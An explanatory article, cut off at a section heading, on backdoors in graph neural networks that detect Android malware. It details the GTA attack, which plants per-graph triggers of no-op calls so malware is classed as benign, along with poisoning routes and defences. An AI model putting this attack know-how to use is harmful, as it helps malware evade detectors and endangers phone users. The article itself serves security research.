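# Backdoors in graph neural networks that detect Android malware

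## How a graph neural network judges an Android app, and what a backdoor is

Android malware detection means deciding whether an Android app is harmful, ideally before anyone installs it. Antivirus companies have traditionally relied on signatures, patterns taken from malware they have already caught, but a signature stops working once the malware's author changes the pattern. Developers of machine-learning detectors instead train a classifier on apps labelled malicious or benign to tell the two apart. Some of these classifiers use a function call graph, whose nodes are the app's functions and whose directed edges show which function calls which. They pass this graph to a graph neural network (GNN), which computes a vector for each node from the node's neighbours.

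Few developers make every part of a detector themselves. They take apps from public archives, labels from shared antivirus scans and sometimes whole models from other people. Someone who tampers with any of these may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the detector give the attacker's chosen answer when a certain pattern, called the trigger, is present. A malware author would choose "benign". When the trigger is absent, the detector works normally.

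### From app package to call graph

An Android app comes as an APK file, which holds its code, resources and a manifest. The manifest lists the permissions the app requests, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and its components, such as screens and background services. The code is bytecode stored in DEX files.

A detector can examine all this without running the app (static analysis), or run the app in a sandbox and record what happens (dynamic analysis). *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. Static analysis takes few computing resources and covers every branch of the code, including those a test run would never reach. However, it misses anything that appears only at run time and works less well on obfuscated code. Detectors built on function call graphs usually use static analysis.

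Most recent studies extract the graph with Androguard, an open-source analysis tool. It reads the DEX file, lists the functions in it, and draws an edge from each function to every function it calls. The graphs are large, averaging 27,000 nodes and 58,000 edges in the dataset of 10,057 that Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025) built for *Better Call Graphs*. An Android app has no single starting point, since the system can launch it in several ways. *MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017), one of the early detectors to use call graphs, handles this by generating a dummy main function that leads to all the real entry points. The graph contains every call that could happen, but any one run of the app follows only some of them.

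Some nodes are functions that the app's developer wrote. Others are API functions, which Android supplies to all apps, such as the one that sends a text message. A malware author can rename the developer's functions but has to call Android's by their real names. For this reason, *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) describes graphs of API calls as resilient to renaming.

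Researchers differ widely in what they attach to each node. Lo, Layeghy and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Neural Network-based Android Malware Classification with Jumping Knowledge*, attach only measures of a function's position in the graph, such as how many functions call it and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Some other detectors mark each node with the permissions its function needs. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HYDRA*, compute eleven statistics about the instructions in each straight-line block of code, such as the numbers of calls and arithmetic operations, and combine them into one vector per function. API functions have no code in the package, so their vectors are computed from their names. Tran, Said and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap*, use each function's name, signature and code length, plus an embedding, which is a vector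 that a language model computes from the function's decompiled source. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) also puts source-code embeddings on the nodes. The choice of features matters for security because whoever writes the app can control them, within limits.

### One round by hand

Take a matrix A with a row and a column for each function, and a 1 wherever the row's function calls the column's. Take another matrix, Z⁽⁰⁾, whose rows are the functions' feature vectors. With slight changes to the notation of Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, the detector then computes

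Z⁽ᵏ⁾ = Aggregate(A, Z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾; θ⁽ᵏ⁾), for k = 1, …, K

z = Readout(Z⁽ᴷ⁾)

y = h(z)

Aggregate mixes each function's vector with those of its neighbours, using weights θ learned in training. After K rounds, a function's vector reflects all the functions within K steps of it. Readout pools all the node vectors into one vector z for the whole app, whatever the size of the graph. The classifier h, often a single layer, turns z into the label y.

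A toy app has four functions. *Start* calls *collect* and *draw*, and *collect* calls *send*. Each function has two features: a 1 if it touches private data or sends messages (0 if not), and its number of instructions in tens. Aggregation replaces each function's vector with the plain average of that vector and the vectors of the functions it calls. The readout is the mean over all functions. Chen and colleagues use this same averaging inside each function to condense its blocks of code into one vector. The example has no trained weights, to keep the arithmetic short.

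| Function | Calls | Features | After one round | After one round, with *pad* added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | *collect*, *draw* (later also *pad*) | (0, 2) | (0.33, 4) | (0.25, 3.5) |
| *collect* | *send* | (1, 4) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| *send* | nothing | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| *draw* | nothing | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| *pad* | nothing | (0, 2) | absent | (0, 2) |
| Mean readout | | | (0.58, 3.75) | (0.45, 3.30) |

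*Start*, for instance, averages (0, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6) and gets (0.33, 4). Suppose the classifier labels an app malicious when the first number of the readout exceeds 0.5. For this app that number is 0.58, so the detector flags it.

Now the author adds *pad*, a harmless function that *start* calls. The app still collects and sends the same data as before, but the first number falls to 0.45 and the app passes. Most of the fall (0.117 out of 0.133) comes from adding a fifth row to the average. The rest comes from *start*, which now averages over four vectors instead of three.

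How far adding *pad* moves the app's vector depends on the readout and, even more, on the size of the graph. Lo and colleagues take the largest value in each column, which on the toy app gives (1, 6) both with and without *pad*. Chen and colleagues sum the function vectors when they pool the whole app, which here would move the vector from (2.33, 15) to (2.25, 16.5). In a graph of 27,000 functions, one more harmless function barely changes a plain average. But in a real network, trained weights determine how far each local pattern moves the vector. A backdoor uses tampered training to make a pattern of a few nodes move the vector much further than its size would suggest.

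### Why graphs, when a list of features is simpler

The usual baseline is Drebin, a 2014 detector that represents an app as a long list of yes-or-no features: hardware it uses, permissions, components, suspicious API calls, network addresses. A linear classifier adds up the weights of the features present. This is fast, and users can see which features led it to classify an app as malware. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these features for a benchmark of 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. They found 501,525 distinct features and kept the 2,390 that varied enough to be useful.

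A list of an app's parts does not show how they connect. Many legitimate apps read contacts and many send messages, but a function that reads contacts and passes them to one that sends messages looks suspicious. Chen and colleagues add that attackers can easily alter permissions and API strings, whereas the overall workflow of a malware family (ransomware has to find files, encrypt them and notify the victim) tends to stay the same from one version to the next.

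*Partition-Matched Evaluation of Community Features under Distribution Shift* (2026) sketches how researchers gradually moved towards graphs. MaMaDroid extracts sequences of API calls from the call graph and replaces each call with the package it belongs to. For every pair of packages, it then computes how often a call to one follows a call to the other. With 340 possible packages, this gives 115,600 transition probabilities, which serve as the features. The order of calls can matter because any app allowed to record audio may call Android's recorder, but some malware does so only after checking which other apps are running. *MalScan*, whose journal version is by Wu, Suo and colleagues (2025), treats the call graph as a social network and measures how central the sensitive API calls are in it. *Contrastive Learning for Robust Android Malware Familial Classification* (2021) uses the same technique,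 with three sets of sensitive calls (260 that correlate most with malware, 112 tied to restrictive permissions, and 70 tied to sensitive operations) and four centrality values for each call. MaMaDroid and MalScan both reduce the graph to a fixed list of numbers chosen by people, whereas a GNN learns its own summary of the graph.

The benefit of using the structure is less certain than these arguments suggest. Onwuzurike and colleagues report that MaMaDroid's average F-measure was 0.87 on apps one year newer than its training data and 0.75 on apps two years newer. (The F-measure, or F1 score, combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) An older detector that counts raw API calls scored 0.46 and 0.42. But a variant of MaMaDroid that keeps the package names and ignores the order of the calls scored 0.81 and 0.76. So most of the gain came from the coarser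 package names, and the order of the calls added nothing on apps two years newer.

In HYDRA, a more recent comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same training procedure on call graphs and on Drebin features. They trained on one year's apps, updated the model every month with a few newly labelled apps, and tested it on the following month. On apps from 2013 to 2015, with 50 new labels a month, the Drebin version missed 48% of malware and the graph version 39%. On apps from 2017 to 2022 the gap nearly closed, and with 100 or more labels a month the Drebin version missed slightly less (31.0% against 33.5% at 200 labels). The graph version still raised fewer false alarms, flagging 0.6% of benign apps against 1.9%. That matters a lot when benign apps outnumber malware nine to one, but it isn't the advantage we would expect from the argument that malicious workflows are stable.

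Kamol and colleagues find that features computed from call graphs drift more over the years than either Drebin-style features or sandbox records. The structure of benign apps changed most. But the study fed summary statistics of the graphs to conventional classifiers, and a GNN that learns its own summary might be less affected by this drift.

### How well the detectors do in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to publish new GNN detectors. *A novel graph neural network-based approach for android malware detection* (Tian, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that refines the call graph, then shows analysts the suspicious parts. The headline scores in this literature are high, often above 90%, but they need some explanation.

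HYDRA, presented at a leading security conference in November 2026, reaches an F1 score of about 96 (out of 100) on apps from 2017 to 2022. In the same test it misses between 28% and 33% of the malware, depending on how many labels it gets. Both can be true only because most of the apps are benign. At its error rates with 50 labels a month, HYDRA would catch about 67 of the malicious apps in a set of 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, and raise about six false alarms. The F1 score for the malware class alone would be about 78. The published figure is probably an average over both classes, weighted by their size, which would be 96. The test data is also sparse towards the end, with only 67 malicious apps from 2022.

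The datasets behind older results have worse problems. MalNet, a collection of 1.2 million call graphs, and its small version MalNet-Tiny, with 5,000 graphs in five classes, are standard datasets for testing GNNs. Hossain and colleagues found that repackaged duplicates make up roughly 40% of MalNet-Tiny, 41% of CICMalDroid, another popular dataset, and 51% of a sample of 100,000 graphs from the full MalNet. When the same graph is in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by memorising it. After they removed the duplicates, the score of one common GNN on MalNet-Tiny fell from 89.7 to 80.3. About 99% of MalNet's apps also date from before 2017, and the few later ones are all benign. Backdoor experiments on such data overstate the "normal" accuracy that the backdoor is supposed to leave intact, because some of that accuracy comes from memorisation.

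The same authors tested three GNNs on their own dataset of newer apps, without duplicates. The GNNs had to sort the apps into 26 types, some with as few as five examples, which is much harder than telling malicious apps from benign ones. They reached accuracies of 60% to 73%, compared with 59.5% for always answering "benign".

Tran and colleagues trained GNNs on MalNet-Tiny and tested them on related malware variants that were absent from it. The best GNN's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 48.2%, where guessing among the five classes would give 20%. Richer node features raised the best result to about 62%, while further training on labelled examples of the new variants raised accuracy to 97%. Kamol and colleagues found a similar decline over time. A conventional classifier trained on call-graph features from 2013 had an F1 score of 92 on apps from 2014, 35 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 27 on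 those from 2018 to 2025. A method that learns from 400 newly labelled apps a month scored 62 on the latest period. Another updating method ended at 6, so retraining doesn't always work. Still, a detector that is never retrained is close to useless within a few years, so its developer has to keep taking in new apps from outside.

### Where the apps, labels and models come from

The apps come mostly from AndroZoo, a continually updated research archive of more than 25 million APKs. It collects apps from Google Play and other stores, including AppChina and Anzhi, and Hossain and colleagues note that it takes in every app from these sources. An outsider can therefore easily add a call graph of their own design to the archive by getting an app into one of the stores, though they can't be sure that a given detector developer will pick it.

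Labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file through some 70 antivirus engines and reports which of them flag it. No human looks at most of the files. Researchers turn the count of engines into a label, and they disagree about the threshold:

| Study | Malicious if flagged by | Benign if flagged by |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 2 or more engines | none |
| Kamol and colleagues | 4 or more (1 to 3: discarded) | none |
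| Chen and colleagues, main test | 15 or more | not specified |

The number of engines that must flag an app before it is labelled malware greatly affects the data. HYDRA had 67 malicious apps from 2022 with a threshold of 15 and, in a larger supplementary sample, 7,607 with a threshold of 4, though the lower threshold made the labels noisier. The threshold also affects how hard label spoofing is. To get a harmless app into the data as malware, an attacker has to make two engines flag it in one study and fifteen in another. An attacker who wants a manipulated app labelled benign has to keep every engine from flagging it, at least where benign apps must have zero flags.

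The model is then retrained. In HYDRA's procedure, it starts each month from last month's weights and learns from 50 to 400 newly labelled apps. Because there are so few, each one has more influence than it would in the original training set. Training also uses the unlabelled apps. An earlier version of the model gives them provisional labels, and training then pulls the vectors of apps with the same label together. An outsider's app could therefore have some influence even if nobody ever labels it, though how much is unknown because Chen and colleagues didn't test for tampering. Because the weights carry over, anything the model learns from a bad batch stays until later training overwrites it.

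Developers also reuse models that somebody else trained, called pre-trained models. They adapt such a model by adding a new classifier and training a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Xi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2016 more than 13.7% of machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used at least one pre-trained model. Some malware detectors use pre-trained models to produce their node features. Tran and colleagues downloaded the language model that embeds their source code from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. HYDRA uses a ready-made embedding for the names of API functions and does not change it during training. There is no sign that anyone tampered with either, but whoever uploads a model can alter its weights before release, and the person who downloads it has no simple way to tell.

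Finally, once the detector is in use, an app's author can change any part of the app it examines, as long as the app still runs.

### Backdoors and their relatives

With these points of entry in view, the definitions are fairly short. In a backdoor attack the attacker interferes twice, once before or during training and once with the finished app. Let f be an honest GNN and f\* the tampered one, each followed by a classifier h. Let t be the trigger, here a small subgraph or a set of code features, and m(G, t) the graph of an app after the attacker has worked the trigger into it. Xi and colleagues, who tried such an attack on Android call graphs among other data, state its two aims as

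h(f\*(m(G, t))) = the attacker's class

h(f\*(G)) = h(f(G))

The first equation describes the attack. The second describes how the attack stays hidden, by having the tampered model give the same outputs as a clean model on graphs without the trigger, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

Poisoning means placing manipulated examples in a model's training data. An attacker can plant a backdoor this way, or by altering the weights of a pre-trained model. An attacker who controls the labels can add the trigger to malware and have it labelled benign, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with benign apps. Most attackers cannot do this when the labels come from VirusTotal, but they can use clean-label poisoning, in which the manipulated examples keep their correct labels. For example, the attacker adds the trigger to apps that really are benign, hoping the model will learn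 to treat the trigger itself as a sign that an app is harmless.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and changes an app until the detector misjudges it, as with *pad* in the toy app. This is often easier than planting a backdoor because it requires no access to anyone's training data, but the attacker has to find a change that fools the detector as it is. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the change in advance and may be able to reuse it on many pieces of malware.

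Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that receive the label the attacker wants. The clean accuracy drop is the accuracy the model loses on ordinary inputs when the backdoor is planted. Both can be misleading in malware detection. If a detector already misses 30% of malware, a success rate of 30% measured on all malware would mean that the trigger has no effect. The success rate is informative only when compared with the miss rate without the trigger, or when the test starts from malware that the detector catches. If one app in ten is malicious, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy could mean that the detector now misses another 10% of all malware.

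An attack can change either the numbers that a detector computes from an app or the app itself. Those numbers, which are the matrices A and Z⁽⁰⁾ or Drebin's list, make up the feature space. Real, working apps make up the problem space, which some authors, including Xi and colleagues, call the input space. An experiment in the feature space can set any number to any value. For example, it can delete the edge from *collect* to *send* by changing a 1 to a 0. Deleting that call in the app itself would stop the stolen data from leaving the phone, which would defeat the attacker's purpose. Adding code is safer than removing it, but one new function with one new call changes the degree of its neighbour, may shift the centrality of functions elsewhere in the graph, and adds its own instruction counts. An attacker may therefore work out an ideal trigger as a set of numbers that no working app produces.

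## A tampered pre-trained graph model tested on Android apps

In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi and colleagues tested whether a backdoor still works when the trigger has to fit into a working app. In their graph trojaning attack (GTA), the attacker changes the weights of a pre-trained GNN and releases the tampered copy. A developer who trusts the copy adds a classifier and uses the result as a detector. On 211 Android apps from AndroZoo, tampered detectors gave the attacker's chosen answer for 94% to 96% of the apps that carried the trigger. Their accuracy on ordinary apps fell by less than two percentage points.

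### What the attacker controls

The attacker alters only the GNN's weights. The victim then trains a classifier h on top of the GNN, using their own apps, and may also train the GNN further. The attacker sees none of this training. In a simpler kind of backdoor, the attacker trains the complete detector and can tie the trigger directly to the label "benign". Here that isn't possible, because the GNN produces only a vector for each app, and the classifier that will turn this vector into a label doesn't exist yet when the attacker tampers with the model.

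The attacker needs some graphs that resemble the victim's. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, re-ran GTA to compare it with their own attack. They gave the attacker 1% of each dataset, and GTA still succeeded on at least 97% of the graphs with a trigger. Their graphs represented molecules, proteins and fingerprints, and were all much smaller than call graphs. Similar graphs are not hard to get for Android, since many developers train on apps from the same archive.

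### The attack's two aims as distances

A backdoor should succeed when the trigger is present and leave behaviour normal when it is absent. Both aims refer to the classifier's output, which the attacker cannot compute without h. Xi and colleagues therefore restate them as distances between the GNN's output vectors. As before, f is the honest GNN, f\* is the tampered one, and m(G, t) is the graph of an app after the attacker inserts the trigger t. Δ is the distance between two vectors.

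attack loss = average of Δ( f\*(m(G, t)), f\*(G′) )

retention loss = average of Δ( f\*(G), f(G) )

In the attack loss, G is a graph from outside the attacker's chosen class and G′ is a graph from inside it. The loss is small when an app with the trigger gets nearly the same vector as apps that belong to the class. In the retention loss, G is any ordinary graph, and the loss is small when the tampered GNN gives it the vector that the untampered GNN would give.

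The toy app from the previous section had the vector (0.58, 3.75), and its detector classified it as malicious. Suppose that most benign apps have vectors close to (0.2, 3), about 0.84 away from the toy app's. If the attacker can bring that distance near zero whenever the trigger is present, the choice of classifier hardly matters, because any classifier that labels the apps around (0.2, 3) benign will probably label the toy app benign too.

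The best trigger depends on how the GNN responds to it, and that response depends on the triggers used in training. Xi and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a bi-level optimisation, in which one search contains another. The outer search looks for the trigger with the smallest attack loss, given the GNN that training with that trigger would produce. The inner search trains the GNN. In practice the attacker alternates between improving the trigger and improving the weights. Minimising the retention loss alone would not plant a backdoor, because that loss is already zero for the untampered GNN, so the attacker also has to train the GNN on graphs that carry the trigger.

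Xi and colleagues tested whether the attack works when the attacker doesn't know the classifier by attaching three classifiers to a tampered GNN. The attack succeeded in 99.5% of cases with naive Bayes, 94.0% with gradient boosting and 90.1% with a random forest, and accuracy on clean graphs fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. The last two classifiers are built from decision trees, which compare single coordinates of the GNN's output vector with fixed thresholds. Two vectors can be close together and still fall on different sides of a threshold, which may explain the lower success rates.

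### Why the trigger differs from graph to graph

The simplest trigger would be one fixed subgraph that the attacker adds to every app. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack of this kind, which plants the backdoor through poisoned training graphs. However, a fixed trigger's effect depends on the graph around it. In the toy app, adding *pad* lowered the first number of the readout by 0.133. In an app with 400 functions in the same proportions, it would lower that number by less than 0.002. A GNN trained to respond to the trigger has to detect it in all these different graphs without responding to similar patterns in ordinary ones.

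GTA instead trains a generator, a small neural network that produces a trigger for each graph. First, an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, computes a vector for every node from its features and surroundings. The generator uses the vectors of the nodes at the chosen spot to determine which of them to connect and what features to give them. A mixing function then finds a suitable subgraph in the original graph and replaces it with the trigger.

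For comparison, Xi and colleagues built two weaker versions of their attack that use a single trigger for all graphs. One connects all the trigger's nodes to each other and optimises only their features, while the other also optimises the connections. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Task | Clean accuracy of the honest model | One trigger, fully connected | One trigger, optimised connections | Trigger made for each graph |
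|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 86.5% | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Fingerprint types | 82.9% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Molecules: activity (AIDS data) | 93.9% | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Molecules: toxicity | 95.4% | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 96.3% | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% |
| Facebook pages | 83.8% | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% |

The tailored trigger beats both fixed triggers on every dataset, though by only 2.5 points on the AIDS molecules. Its lead over the better fixed trigger is largest on the Bitcoin data, where the model labels single nodes inside one big network and the attacker has to overcome the influence of the target node's neighbours. The Windows row, with 1,300 call graphs, is closest to Android malware detection. GTA succeeded on every graph there, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But a single well-designed trigger succeeded on 94.4%, so an attacker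 willing to accept some failures could do without a generator.

In the Windows test, Xi and colleagues changed only the graphs and did not rebuild any programs. The victim's task also used the same dataset as the pre-training, which favors the attacker. In two tests on molecules, where conditions were less favorable, they tampered with GNNs that others had pre-trained on ChEMBL, a large chemistry database, and applied them to the activity and toxicity tasks. The attack succeeded in 99.0% and 96.4% of cases. These two tests come closest to using a tampered model from a public repository, but Xi and colleagues ran no equivalent test for malware.

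### From graphs to working apps

In its general form, GTA replaces part of a graph with the trigger. *GraphBackdoor*, a simplified version of the code that Xi and colleagues later released, does this by deleting every edge among the chosen nodes, overwriting their features and then adding the generated edges in both directions. This is harmless for a molecule in a benchmark, because nobody has to synthesise the result. In a call graph, it would delete calls that the app needs and make pairs of functions call each other. Bilot and colleagues therefore rule out removing nodes or edges from call graphs.

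For the Android study, Xi and colleagues therefore added constraints. Every change to the graph had to correspond to a possible change in the app, the app's original functions had to remain intact, and where possible users should notice nothing. They met these constraints by adding calls that do nothing (no-ops) and leaving the existing calls in place. They illustrate this with a neighbourhood of five functions, some of which handle pausing and resuming the app.

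Xi and colleagues tested two detectors, both based on a graph convolutional network, a standard type of GNN. One used only the pattern of calls and had a clean accuracy of 95.3%. The other also used features of each function and reached 98.1%. They attacked each detector twice, once with triggers that satisfied the constraints and once with triggers that could change the graph in any way.

| Detector uses | Trigger placed in | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy drop |
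|---|---|---|---|
| Calls only | Working apps | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| Calls only | Unconstrained graphs | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Calls and features | Working apps | 96.2% | 1.9% |
| Calls and features | Unconstrained graphs | 100% | 0.9% |

The attacker loses three or four points under the constraints, less than one might expect. A call graph has many places to add a call, so a generator that adapts to each graph can presumably make a different change when one is forbidden.

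The result for the detector that uses only calls is notable because the trigger can change nothing but calls. Dong and colleagues tested a version of GTA that optimises only the trigger's connections. Against GNNs that also used node features, it succeeded on 48% to 62% of the AIDS molecules and 77% to 84% of the proteins and fingerprints, and it lowered clean accuracy on the molecules by 10 to 26 points. So adding calls may be enough to attack a GNN that uses only calls, but not one that learns mostly from what is inside each function. Newer detectors are of the second kind, because they use instruction counts and embeddings of source code. To control those features, an attacker would have to write suitable code into the added functions. Xi and colleagues' experiment predates such features.

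Both measures in the table show how often the detector misjudged a modified app. They don't show whether the modified malware still caused harm on a phone, but the constraints make this likely, since an added no-op leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

### How much 211 apps can show

The study is small. Even MalNet-Tiny, the dataset in *A Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2023), has 24 times as many call graphs. Training the detector also requires part of the data, so the test used even fewer apps.

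The test set probably had 106 apps, assuming that each percentage comes from a single run. All eight percentages in the table, and both clean accuracies, correspond to whole numbers of apps out of 106. For example, 100 of 106 is 94.3% and 103 of 106 is 97.2%, and no smaller total gives both figures. *GraphBackdoor* also trains on half the data by default, which for 211 apps leaves 106 for testing. With a test set of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the main result, 94.3%, is about 88% to 97%.

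On that reading, the attacker loses three apps with one detector and four with the other because of the constraints on working apps, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The penalty is probably modest, but we cannot conclude that it is three or four points. The accuracy drops of 0.9% and 1.9% correspond to one and two apps, and a test of this size cannot distinguish a backdoor that lowers accuracy by one point from one that lowers it by four or five. The difference is important for a detector in daily use, because a loss of a few points would show up in routine testing and might lead the developer to discard the model.

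It is also not certain which apps counted as trials. *GraphBackdoor* computes two success rates. The attack success rate includes every test graph with a trigger, even those already in the attacker's class, while the flip rate leaves these out. An attacker who wants the answer "benign" gains nothing when a benign app is still classified as benign. If Xi and colleagues had counted only apps from the other class, the total should have been about half of 106, but no whole number of successes out of a total between 37 and 70 rounds to 97.2%. The Android figures therefore probably include both classes.

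How much this inflates the result depends on how many apps were in each class. Suppose each class had 53 test apps, and all six failures occurred among the apps whose label the attack had to change. The attack then succeeded on 47 of 53, or 89%, with a confidence interval of about 77% to 95%. That is lower than 94.3% but still a strong effect. The untampered detector made only five mistakes on all 106 apps, so without a trigger it would have mislabeled at most five of those 53.

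The direction of the attack is less clear. Xi and colleagues chose the target class for its size, not because a malware author would want it, and *GraphBackdoor*, which leaves out the Android part, does not settle which class it was. If the target was "benign", the experiment shows malware passing as harmless. If it was "malicious", the experiment shows harmless apps raising alarms when they carry the trigger, which someone could use to sabotage a competitor's app but not to hide malware. The method treats the two classes alike, so a backdoor in the other direction would probably work too, though perhaps not equally well. In malware, the trigger has to outweigh suspicious calls that the malware must keep, while a benign app has no such calls.

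It would also help to know how the untampered GNN classifies the modified apps. Added calls can make even an untampered detector misclassify an app, and Bilot and colleagues describe an evasion attack on Android call graphs with success rates above 90%. The same effect may explain some of GTA's success, especially since its generator can adapt the trigger to each app. The results on Windows malware and molecules have the same ambiguity.

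Finally, the experiment used one small set of apps, so it gives little evidence about what happens when the victim's apps differ from the attacker's. It also doesn't show how long a backdoor lasts in a detector that is updated every month, as HYDRA is. Further training might gradually erase the backdoor. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), which tests a repair method against GTA and two other attacks on four graph datasets, starts from the premise that ordinary fine-tuning with little clean data is not enough to remove a backdoor. That premise may not apply to a malware detector that gets new data every month for years.

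### Attempts to find or weaken the backdoor

Xi and colleagues tried two defences. One was Neural Cleanse, which other researchers developed for image classifiers and which inspects the model. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would push inputs from all the other classes into that one. This change should be unusually small for the attacker's class if the model has a backdoor, so a model is suspect when one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

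Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse's search to graphs, looking for small subgraphs that were either fully connected or had optimised connections. The search missed the backdoor, mainly because Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on all graphs, while GTA makes a different trigger for each. There may be no single pattern that activates the backdoor on every graph. A defender could try to search for a trigger generator instead, but the space of possible generators is far larger.

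Malware detection adds two difficulties. First, Neural Cleanse in its usual form looks for an outlier among the classes, but a malware detector may have only two, "malicious" and "benign". Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so neither can be the outlier. Second, GNNs without backdoors also have small weaknesses. The toy detector had no backdoor, yet adding one function was enough to change its output. A small pattern that changes the classification of many graphs is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

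The other defence, randomized smoothing, leaves the model unchanged. The defender makes many random samples of a graph, each with some nodes removed and some features blanked out, runs the detector on each one and takes the majority answer. If the trigger is small, many samples will lack part of it and may fail to activate the backdoor. Removing more of the graph is more likely to disrupt the trigger, but it also destroys more of the information that the detector needs to classify apps.

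Dong and colleagues measured this trade-off for GTA on their three datasets with three types of GNN. They removed 40% of the nodes and blanked out 40% of the features of the remaining ones. GTA's success rate fell from 98–100% to 71–89%. The lowest rate was on proteins, where it had been 98%. The untampered models lost between 0.8 and 7.3 points of accuracy under the same changes. The fixed trigger's success rate fell further than GTA's in all nine combinations of dataset and GNN, ending between 61% and 78%.

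Smoothing therefore weakens GTA, but the attack still works most of the time. All five nodes of a five-node trigger, the default size in *GraphBackdoor*, survive in only about 8% of such samples, so the backdoor in these tests presumably also responded to parts of its trigger. Dong and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smaller changes to the features of more nodes without changing the edges. Its success rate stayed at 94% or above under smoothing.

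These results may not carry over directly to malware, because the graphs in Dong and colleagues' tests had between 8 and 39 nodes on average, while call graphs have thousands. Random removal might work better on a large graph, where a detector can lose many functions and still recognise the app's general type. Or it could make detection worse, because the malicious part of an app can be small, and samples without it would look benign. The defender would also have to classify every app many times.

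Xi and colleagues acknowledge a more direct defence for Android. The added calls do nothing, so a defender might find and remove them before building the graph, which would also remove the trigger they form. This would work whatever the GNN had learned, and unlike Neural Cleanse it doesn't depend on the trigger being the same in every app. How well it works depends on how recognisable the calls are. A program analysis tool can easily spot a call to an empty function, but proving that more complicated code has no effect can be very hard.

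### What came after

GTA has strongly influenced research on graph backdoors. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) counts it among the pioneering works, and according to *BadImplant* (2026), almost all later attacks on graph classification also replace a subgraph. Most of this work has moved away from malware, though. The survey classifies the later attacks as attacks on general GNNs, with no particular application, and newer attacks are usually tested on molecules, proteins or social networks. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with a tampered pre-trained GNN on working Android apps.

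*PoisonedGNN* (2023), the closest work in spirit, attacks GNNs that look for security problems in hardware circuit designs. Like altered malware, an altered circuit must still do what it did before. The trigger is a chain of extra logic operations that together leave the output unchanged, and the researchers checked the circuits with and without it for functional equivalence. An Android app is much harder to check because it has many entry points and its behavior depends on the network, the user and the phone. A few test runs can show that the app still starts, but not that it always behaves as before.

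The simplified release, *GraphBackdoor*, also limits what others can learn from repeating the work. It drops the distance between vectors and trains directly on labels, which Xi and colleagues found similarly effective and much simpler. Training on labels requires a classifier, so tests of GTA that use this release only cover an attacker who already has one. They provide little evidence about the claim that made the original threat model interesting, which is that the attacker doesn't need one.

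### Do detector developers use other people's models?

This attack assumes that the victim downloads a GNN from a stranger, and antivirus companies probably have little reason to take that risk. They have more malware samples than almost anyone else, along with their own labels. Training a call-graph GNN also takes little compute compared with training a large language model, so downloading a trained one saves little. And malware changes so fast that a published detector becomes much less useful within a few years.

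To show that reuse is common in machine learning generally, Xi and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that more than 13.7% of machine-learning projects on GitHub reuse pre-trained models. The figure is ten years old and covers every kind of application. Image and language models, which are expensive to train and useful for many tasks, probably account for most of it. We can infer almost nothing from it about how often antivirus companies reuse models.

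There is better evidence that researchers share complete malware detectors. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of evasion attacks on Windows malware detectors, uses a pre-trained version of MalGraph, a GNN that works on call graphs. The model and its alarm threshold come from an earlier paper by another team, and the 210,251 Windows programs it was trained on come from the group that designed MalGraph. If someone had tampered with the weights before they were reused, the later results would have been wrong and nobody would have noticed. A backdoor could spread this way, but it would affect academic experiments rather than people's phones.

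Another reply is that the model doesn't have to be public. A contractor, an employee or a company that supplies detection software could make the same changes to the weights. I think this seems the more plausible threat to companies, and GTA's mathematics would be the same. But an insider with that much access might also know the classifier, and could then use a simpler attack. They could also add the malware to a list of approved apps, which requires no machine learning.

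Developers do download parts of detectors, such as the language model that Tran and colleagues used to embed source code. An attacker might be able to plant a backdoor by tampering with the embedding model, even if a company trains its own GNN. GTA does not test this. Its attacker controls the network that aggregates the call graph, whereas an embedding model processes one function at a time and influences the graph only through node features.

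On balance, the objection holds for large antivirus companies, at least until someone shows that they use outside GNNs. It is weaker for small developers and research groups, which have fewer apps and more reason to start from an existing model. But even a company that trains its own model from scratch gets many of its apps and labels from outside.

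## Backdoors planted through poisoned training graphs

An attacker can also exploit a developer's reliance on outside apps without tampering with the model. They add a trigger to some graphs and get those graphs into the training data, so the model learns the backdoor when the developer trains it. Researchers have developed such attacks on graphs of molecules, images and social networks, and the two newest, both from 2026, succeed more than 90% of the time in nearly all their main tests. But none of the poisoning studies discussed here used call graphs, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* that backdoor threats have so far been seen only in academic research.

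### A random subgraph and a changed label

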